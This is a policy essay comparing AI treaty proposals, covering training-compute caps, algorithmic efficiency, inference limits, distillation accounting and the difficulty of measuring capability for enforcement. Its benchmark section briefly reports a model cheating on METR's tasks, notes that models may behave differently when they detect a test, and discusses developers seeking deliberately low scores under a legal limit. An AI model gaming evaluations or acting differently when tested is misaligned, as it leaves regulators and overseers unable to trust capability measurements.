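Licensing without a ban has more support in Washington. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But The Standard describes an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before release, so any approvals are presumably voluntary for now. A release licence might not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. ControlAI's training licence would at least give the regulator a say before a model exists.

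## Caps on training compute as algorithms improve

Aguirre and MIRI's team both want to license training runs and cap the computation each run can use. Aguirre sets the cap at 10^27 FLOP and MIRI's team at 10^24 FLOP. If governments never lowered these caps, they would permit more capable systems every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

### Two caps a thousandfold apart

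| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: approval and monitoring start |
| 10^24 | MIRI: cap |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: cap |

A training run at MIRI's cap would use a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and one five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July. Aguirre's cap would allow a run with twice as much computation as Grok 4's. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded MIRI's cap by mid-2025.

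The caps differ so much mainly because they serve different purposes. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre accepts that a compute limit probably won't prevent a dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low. He relies on liability law and the risk tiers to deal with AGI, so his cap only has to stop a runaway to superintelligence. A high cap is also easier to enforce, since only a few companies can get near it.

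MIRI's cap, together with restrictions on research, has to stop general progress. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They therefore chose a level below the one at which they expect danger from 2025 algorithms, to leave some room for better algorithms. They also considered what people could do without inspectors noticing. Sixteen H100s, the most the treaty would leave unmonitored in one cluster, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

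Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties often contain numerical limits. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. But the power of a 150-kiloton explosion doesn't change over time, whereas 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year as algorithms improve.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, adopting it doubles a developer's effective compute.

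This gives a simple way to estimate how long a cap would hold. Suppose that efficiency grows g-fold each year, so that after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. Suppose also that somebody has already trained a model with R times as much compute as the cap allows. A run at the cap will match that model when g^t = R, which means that:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

For MIRI's cap and Grok 4, R is 500. If g is 3, t is 6.21 divided by 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The table shows how t varies with g, using rates that researchers have proposed.

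| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years for a 10^24 run to match Grok 4 | Date, counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | Early 2031 |
| 6 | 3.5 | Around the end of 2028 |
| 16 | 2.2 | Autumn 2027 |
| 60 | 1.5 | Early 2027 |

This time is counted from when a developer trains the larger model rather than from when the cap takes effect. If a treaty came into force in 2028, much of the time would already have passed, or all of it at the faster rates. The cap wouldn't have failed on any of these dates, because Grok 4 isn't superintelligence. But efficiency would keep growing, and after the same number of years again, a legal run would have 500 times Grok 4's effective compute.

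By the same formula, the thousandfold gap between the two caps equals about 6.3 years of algorithmic progress if g is 3, and less than two years if g is 60.

ControlAI wants its measures to hold for 20 years. At g = 3, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion in that period, so a government would have to lower its cap by the same factor to keep effective compute constant. MIRI's cap would fall to about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a third of a second. Aguirre's would fall to what the same chip can perform in about five minutes. Nobody could enforce limits like these. These figures also imply that someone could train a model like Grok 4 on a single chip in under three minutes, which is hard to believe. Efficiency presumably can't grow this fast for 20 years, but nobody knows when it will slow down.

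### Where the estimates come from

Early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that such an estimate could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult target. Aguirre cites a faster rate for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, and says that if the most capable systems improved that quickly, a compute limit wouldn't be useful for long.

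The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used a statistical model to relate the performance of 230 language models to their size, training data and year. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Parker Whitfill shows that the estimate is too low if the developers with the most compute also had the best algorithms, and too high if they had worse ones. Other estimates are similar, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes.

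Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a longer record than any single test could give, because models soon get nearly everything right on a test and it stops distinguishing between them. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability score, C. They then related this score to training compute, F:

C = k ln(F) + b

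Here k is how much capability extra compute produces, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in size. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

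This calculation relies heavily on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues report a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the treaty. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on an index of test scores, he found the model that had reached it with the least training compute so far and tracked how that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about sixtyfold. His overall guess was twentyfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

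The individual results range from about twofold a year at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that a couple of inefficient models, including Grok 3, had inflated the trend by setting a starting point with very high compute. Scher removed them and still got sixteenfold and 44-fold. The commenter accepted this, but noted that newer models may do better partly because their developers train for the tests. The two disagreed much less about the rate than about the method. Scher's forecast for the following year implied a twentyfold fall in compute, and the commenter's implied about a thirteenfold fall.

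The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's period includes the rapid improvements in post-training since then. Ho and colleagues also excluded models that had learned from a stronger model's outputs, while Scher included them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reviews the main estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, a run at MIRI's cap would match Grok 4 after 2.7 years.

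Scher's faster rates are probably the right ones for the table above, because a developer working under the cap could still learn from existing models. They are less useful for predicting when a capped run would surpass every existing model, because by then developers would have no stronger model to copy and would have to rely on new ideas.

### Whether a cap would also slow the algorithms

All these estimates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their training compute. If better algorithms depend on larger runs, efficiency would grow more slowly under a cap.

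Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings were about the same at every scale they tried. The main exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated that the saving would be about 350-fold at the scale of 2023 models.

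Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and attributed most of it to changes that matter more in larger runs. Improvements that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6-fold in that period. If a cap left only such improvements, it would take about 70 years before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most valuable advances depend on compute, while the others reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold.

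Seventy years is very optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above about 10^18 FLOP, so they extrapolated a long way, and they didn't test better data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is also high enough for a new design to show most of its advantages. Models under the cap might improve very little for years, then suddenly improve a great deal if somebody found another improvement as important as the transformer.

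Such a discovery may not need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original experiments behind 36 improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, could still have developed about half of them. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. This is 25,000 times less than MIRI's cap, and far below the level at which MIRI's inspectors would need to approve a run.

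Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His caps are stricter than the treaty's because they limit a researcher's total computation over a given period, while the treaty limits each training run. His figures omit failed experiments and work inside closed companies, so the discoveries took more computation than he counted. The computation used to develop new improvements was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, Barnett expects that a cap near 10^24 could begin to slow progress by 2028.

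Barnett counts discoveries, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helps, so both could easily be right. Researchers can discover a method with little computation and still need a very large run to get its full benefit. If so, a cap would reduce g without bringing it close to 1. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for leading models in recent years. GPT-5 scores about one point more than GPT-4, so at that rate capped developers would take three or four years to make an equivalent jump. But this estimate assumes that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

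### Lowering the cap, and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve, as Aguirre's international agency could do. If g is 3, a cap has to fall by two-thirds every year to keep effective compute constant. Aguirre's cap would reach MIRI's starting level in a little over six years. MIRI's cap would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four, and 16 H100s could then violate it in about a week, so inspectors would have to look for very small groups of chips.

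Nobody knows g well enough to set a schedule in advance. If a treaty's schedule were based on a g of 3 and the true value was 10, the effective compute of a legal run would grow about 400-fold in five years. If the schedule were based on 10 and the true value was 3, the cap after five years would be about 400 times tighter than necessary and would forbid a lot of harmless work.

MIRI's draft sensibly leaves the schedule open. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the capabilities of the resulting models to keep an updated estimate of g. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval, which would restore the higher cap. It would be safer to let a reduction stand until both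 countries agreed to reverse it, though this might make them less willing to sign.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. It wouldn't change what a cap allows, but more people could afford to break the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold each year.

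Governments could add capability triggers, which would apply to any model that tests showed to have dangerous abilities, however little computation it used. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken a rule like this. MIRI's draft has a version that would let inspectors pause a monitored run if the model showed worrying abilities. But a trigger can only work once there is a model to test, and by then someone may be able to steal the model. It also requires tests that reliably find dangerous abilities.

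MIRI's other remedy is to restrict research, which would reduce g. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. This would stop developers from openly using a new discovery at scale, but people could still make one in smaller experiments, so the treaty also has to restrict the research directly. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A cap that falls steadily can't allow for a jump like that unless it starts with a large margin.

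### Compute as a proxy for danger

A more basic objection is that training compute doesn't measure danger. Aguirre himself calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and in many cases compute doesn't track capability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, but used about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released months later.

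Capability can also be a poor guide to risk. A large weather-prediction model might be extremely capable but pose no threat, while Aguirre notes that an expert virology system might deserve strict regulation even if it could do nothing else. MIRI's draft accommodates some harmless cases by letting the technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft has no equivalent provision for a small model that turns out to be dangerous, apart from the power to pause monitored runs and lower the thresholds.

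Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can predict those reliably before training, so they use compute as an "available proxy", without claiming that it is a good measure. An inspector can check how much compute was used to train a model without judging how intelligent the model is. Compute also tracks capability reasonably well among models made with similar methods at around the same time. Most of the exceptions involve models made with different methods or in different years.

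This is a good defence of compute as a first filter. A filter leaves more room for error than a cap, because regulators look more closely at the models it flags and clear the harmless ones, and other rules can still catch a dangerous model that slipped under the threshold. MIRI accepts that its low cap will forbid many harmless models in order to stop the dangerous ones. Aguirre's cap forbids very little, so his plan depends much more on whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model below it.

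## Caps on running models and improving them after training

A cap on a model's first big training run doesn't limit what people do with the model afterwards. They can let it reason for longer, run many copies, give it tools, train it further, or use it to teach another model. Existing rules mostly don't cover the first three. The EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice place no duties on inference, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

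### Longer reasoning

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, then runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation on each question. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is Aguirre's cap. Longer reasoning alone could therefore make up most of the thousandfold difference between the two caps.

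The 0.7 is a compromise between estimates ranging from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5, the same model would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and at 1, like one trained with 10^28. To set a safe limit on inference, a regulator would need a much more precise estimate than researchers have.

Lawmakers would also have to predict where the gains from more computation stop. Ord says that many techniques reach a plateau, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model like GPT-4. But companies are quickly learning to use more. In one demonstration, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. The gains are largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and where people would need a long time to find it. AI research involves many such tasks.

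Ord's clearest measurement of the effect of extra computation comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. It uses a neural network that suggests moves and a search program that consults the network thousands of times to look ahead. With the search, it had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, far above the best humans, who are in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the same network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the gain from extra computation is probably smaller for less well-defined work.

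Longer reasoning competes with running more copies, since both use the same chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if each copy uses 100 times as much computation per task, the owner can do only 1% as many tasks. A limit on operations per second would restrict both the length of reasoning and the number of copies. It would hardly restrict the use of tools, which can make a modest model much more useful while adding little computation of their own.

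### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, the larger model it released a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

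In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match a model that had $200 million of pre-training by spending $20 million on pre-training, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests. The faster estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include some of this gain, so adding the two together would double-count it.

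According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept increasing the size of its models as it had in the past. That would have reached Aguirre's cap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a tenth as much.

But the savings were partly a one-off. OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was short of time and because reinforcement learning takes more testing on a large one. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Epoch AI thought such growth could last little more than a year before post-training made up a large part of total training computation, so it expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-4.5. Once post-training uses that much computation, a training cap that includes it will limit it too.

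Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model can become the legal provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training. An outside company could therefore turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, with a gain equivalent to ten times the pre-training compute, and stay well below the EU's threshold.

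### Counting the teacher's computation

Distillation is harder to cap, because a small training run can pass on much of what a very large one produced. Ord describes how a developer might distill repeatedly, by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and then starting again with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from random play, and within three days beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Ord isn't sure that the method would work as well for language models.

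*Keep the Future Human* has accounting rules meant to cover this. They start from an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and trace back every computation that could have changed it, including the training run and data preparation. *Keep the Future Human* calls the result a "compute causal graph". An earlier computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. If another AI wrote some of the data, that AI's training also counts, as does the training of any AI that taught it. The tracing stops wherever a person made a significant change to the input.

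Here is how the rules would apply to a distilled model:

| Step | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10^26 |
| Teacher, with 10^12 parameters, writes 50 trillion tokens of training text | 1 × 10^26 |
| Training the student on that text | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| Student's total under Aguirre's rules | 10.5 × 10^26 |

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and a model's parameters are mostly its weights. The teacher is legal under Aguirre's cap of 10^27, but the student is just over it when the teacher's training is included, even though the student's own training run was a twentieth of the cap. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would allow the developer to leave out the teacher's training and report a far smaller total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole".

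Aguirre's rules also have a loophole, because they don't define a "significant" human change. The developer in the example could pay people to edit the teacher's text and then argue that the teacher no longer counts. But a strict definition would count too much computation. The web is full of text that people have copied from chatbots without changing it, so the computation behind all those chatbots would count toward the total for any new model trained on web pages. Three chatbots the size of Grok 4 would put the model over the cap before its own training began. The rules need a minimum amount of AI text below which a source doesn't count.

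Models that a developer trains and then discards don't count if a person chose to discard them. This exclusion may cover a great deal of computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training runs or serving customers. Leaving out failed experiments is reasonable because they aren't part of the final model, but developers use the lessons from them to build it, and unlimited computation for experiments makes it much easier to get the most out of a capped run. If a program chose which model to keep, the discarded models would apparently count, so a company that automated its research could see its totals rise sharply.

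All of this has to be checked, and *Keep the Future Human* suggests that a standards body such as America's NIST write the detailed rules. Companies would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the total to each output. An auditor can compare the claimed size of a training run with the number of chips and the hours they ran, but it is much harder to establish who or what wrote trillions of words of training text, and whether a person changed them enough to matter. Aguirre's answer to distillation depends on auditing that part of the count, and no tested method for doing so exists.

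### What 10^20 FLOP/s would allow

Aguirre's cap on running AI is 10^20 FLOP/s. That equals 100,000 H100s working at full speed, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. His figures imply about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth about $500 million. The number is presumably lower because B200s do low-precision arithmetic much faster. A cap would have to specify the precision of the arithmetic it counts, as MIRI's draft does.

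Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Ord uses 10^12 parameters as a typical size for a model of GPT-4's level. Each token then takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so the cap allows 50 million tokens per second. Some models use only part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, according to the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, so it needs far less compute to run. The table also shows MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

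| Hardware at full speed | Model using 10^12 parameters | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s (Aguirre's cap) | 50 million tokens per second | 1.35 billion tokens per second |
| 16 H100s (largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored) | 8,000 tokens per second | 216,000 tokens per second |

Actual speeds would be several times lower because chips spend much of their time moving data. Still, if each copy writes 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, Aguirre's cap would allow a million copies of the larger model or 27 million of DeepSeek-R1.

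The cap also wouldn't do much to stop a model from reasoning at length about a single question. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from the larger model takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If that rose ten-thousandfold, as in Ord's example, the answer would use a fifth of what the cap allows each second. The cap would mainly restrict running very large numbers of copies, or running models much bigger than today's. This fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence while leaving AGI to other rules, but models could still become more capable by reasoning for longer while staying under the cap.

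It also isn't clear what the limit applies to. *Keep the Future Human* describes it in one place as a limit on an AI "system", meaning connected neural networks and other software, and in another as a limit on "AI model outputs". Its table of risk tiers refers to any "model" that exceeds the figure. If the limit applied to a model, the company behind a popular chatbot could exceed it just by having too many customers, even if none of them did anything dangerous. If it applied to each user, one person could open several accounts to get around it. A limit for each data centre would be the easiest to check, but owners can spread inference across several sites much more easily than training, and one site may serve thousands of unrelated customers.

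Aguirre's accounting rules suggest a better way to count copies that work together. He defines the inference rate as the computation that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. Two customers' unrelated conversations with the same chatbot count separately because neither affects the other. But if a million copies divide up a research project and read each other's results, the final report depends on computation by all of them, so the whole group should count as one system.

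Some cases are still unclear. The copies might exchange a short summary once a day, or a human manager might rewrite each team's findings before passing them on, which would arguably break the chain of communication. The essay doesn't define how much communication turns many systems into one. Without a definition that inspectors can apply, two honest companies could report very different figures for the same set-up.

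A stricter limit in the essay's main text could also help here. It would forbid any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP of training and inference combined, whereas the appendixes apply that number only to training. A group of copies running continuously at the maximum rate would reach the stricter limit in about 116 days, or sooner with their training included, so it would restrict long projects as well as fast ones.

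### MIRI's and ControlAI's approaches

MIRI's treaty has no cap on inference. People could keep using models trained before it took effect, including those above the training cap. Many of these models can be downloaded, so a ban on using them would be nearly impossible to enforce. The treaty would instead limit how much people could improve them. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, and count any further training of an older model as post-training.

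This limit is fairly tight. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or about $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP. At that price, the $2 million spent on post-training in Epoch's illustration would buy twenty times the compute the treaty allows. By the treaty team's rounded figures, DeepSeek-R1 used about 10^24 FLOP more than DeepSeek-V3, the model its developers built it from, so the treaty would probably have forbidden turning V3 into R1 too.

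The draft treaty doesn't say whether several smaller runs on the same model count together, although inspectors would have to approve each one above 10^22 FLOP and could presumably refuse. It also doesn't count a teacher model's computation. For runs that need approval, it relies on a list of permitted methods, which covers ways of generating training data. Prompting, and presumably the use of most tools, falls outside the treaty's definition of those methods because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

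Scher and colleagues don't restrict inference because controlling it would be more invasive. Inspectors can detect the training of a new AI more easily than dangerous research by an existing one. In August 2025, the team judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is more than a year old. People may legally keep running any model released before the treaty takes effect, so the case for leaving inference unrestricted weakens each time companies release a stronger one. The team warned that better use of inference could undermine the agreement if governments waited.

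ControlAI instead requires a new licence when a model or product gains significant capabilities. Because the scheme judges products by what they can do, a regulator can consider new tools, longer reasoning or a team of copies without converting these into FLOP, so it doesn't need an equation like Ord's. But somebody has to report the change. The company that trains a model, the company that sells access to it and the customer who connects it to tools may all be different, and only some of them will hold licences.

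Governments would have some means of watching how people use models. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that for fifteen of them at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. The ratings cover commercial services, so they are of little use for judging models that people run on their own machines. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running the models itself, which is the case that matters most to an international ban.

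## Measuring capability well enough to enforce a limit

A rule based on a system's capabilities avoids the problem of converting tools and long reasoning into FLOP, but someone has to measure those capabilities. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence depends on such measurements. ControlAI's American policy brief also proposes using "general intelligence benchmarks", alongside compute thresholds, to decide which companies to regulate, but it doesn't name a benchmark and leaves the thresholds to an expert board.

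That board would need a measurement that could show, before training or soon afterwards, whether a system was getting close to the forbidden level. The measurement would also have to stand up in court. With prison sentences at stake under the US bill, defence lawyers would ask why the regulator chose this test, who set the limit, and whether another laboratory would have got the same score. A competent lawyer could cast doubt on any of the tests in use in late 2026.

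### Temperature before thermometers

The final phase of *A Narrow Path* calls for a "robust science and metrology of intelligence", metrology being the science of measurement. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti compared the study of intelligence today to the study of temperature a few centuries ago, when people could feel that one thing was hotter than another but had no scale. People also have a strong sense that a flower is more intelligent than a rock, and a mouse more intelligent than a flower, he said, but nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person.

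With a proper scale for intelligence, regulators could find the level at which a system becomes too intelligent to control, subtract a safety margin, and prohibit any system above the resulting limit.

Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for this. As a start, he would test AI systems on the jobs that remote workers do, and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold. This would catch a model that became far more capable through better algorithms while staying under the cap. He prefers this test to ever harder exams, which may show that one company's model is two points ahead of another's, but not whether either could replace a salesperson. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI have since built a similar test, the Remote Labor Index. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, it tests whether AI can automate a wide range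 of real projects that people do on computers.

Intelligence may not be comparable across systems in the way temperature is. Heat flows from the hotter of two objects to the colder, so which one is hotter doesn't depend on the thermometer. But if one system is better at mathematics and another is better at planning, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum between two views. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that researchers could measure in any system. Pluralists think it is a collection of different capacities that depend on context, and that no single measure can capture them. Miotti sounds like a realist, since he calls intelligence the ability to accomplish goals and "a physical phenomenon like any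 other". If the pluralists are right, regulators will need several measures of intelligence instead of one.

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and because AI already outperforms people at some things. He separates autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how broad its scope is and how well it adapts) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive tasks). A regulator could try to measure each separately, for example autonomy by hours of unsupervised work and generality by the number of fields a system can handle. But intelligence still covers every kind of cognitive task, so a measure of it would be about as hard to build as ControlAI's. Aguirre's definition of AGI also compares systems with top human experts on all three traits, so a regulator would have to find three limits to enforce.

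### What an enforceable measure requires

A test that decides whether a system is legal needs at least these properties:

- Validity: it measures the ability that the law forbids, rather than skill at taking the test.
- Repeatability: different examiners get the same result for the same system.
- No ceiling: the scale continues well past the legal limit and past the best existing systems.
- Resistance to gaming: a developer can't change the result without changing what the system can do.
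- Prediction: results from smaller models show roughly what a larger training run will produce.

The exact level of a capability limit can be somewhat arbitrary, but people need to agree on how to measure capability. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour works because everyone agrees on how fast 70 is, even though nobody can prove that the limit should be 70 rather than 68.

### One model with several scores

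On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The scores differed because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score came from its standard harness, which doesn't favour any company. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model works with. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to use when comparing the model with those of other companies.

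A common harness makes comparisons between companies fairer, but the higher score is more relevant to deciding whether a system is dangerous, because customers and people who steal the model can write better harnesses too. If the law had set a limit of 80%, Astra would have been legal with one harness and illegal with the other. Somebody could also write a new harness a year after a regulator licensed a model and push the model over the limit without changing its weights.

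*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) calls for evaluation reports to record the version of the system, its environment, the exact task, how testers tried to draw out its abilities, and what counted as success. More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to the document after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Such reports would let a second laboratory repeat the test, but lawmakers would still have to choose the harness, which is the software that runs the model during a test.

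METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had an even wider spread of results in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The figure is lowest when those runs count as failures and highest when they count as successes. METR doesn't consider the figures robust. It had already warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which two of the three figures exceed.

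It isn't obvious how a regulator should score a model that finds the answers to a test instead of working them out. The model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding the answers may take a lot of skill, and that may be just the kind of skill that worries regulators.

A legal limit would give companies, which currently want high scores, a reason to seek low ones, and they could get them quite easily. A developer could submit Astra's 62.7%, count every cheated task as a failure, or give the model fewer tools and less time to reason. The regulator would therefore have to run the tests itself and try hard to get the best performance out of the system. Casper and Mindermann describe "double-blind" testing, in which examiners can't see a model's weights and the developer can't find out exactly which tests they ran. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder to prepare a model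 for the tests. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Faulty questions and perfect scores

In SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, models try to fix real software faults and automatic checks grade their work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Faulty checks lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a fixed correction can't make the scores accurate.

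Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June Epoch AI had published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

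A regulator that adopted Tier 4 in July 2025 would have had a working test for 14 months, less time than many laws take to pass. Astra and any system much better at mathematics would now get the same score on it.

### What a limit at "human level" would forbid

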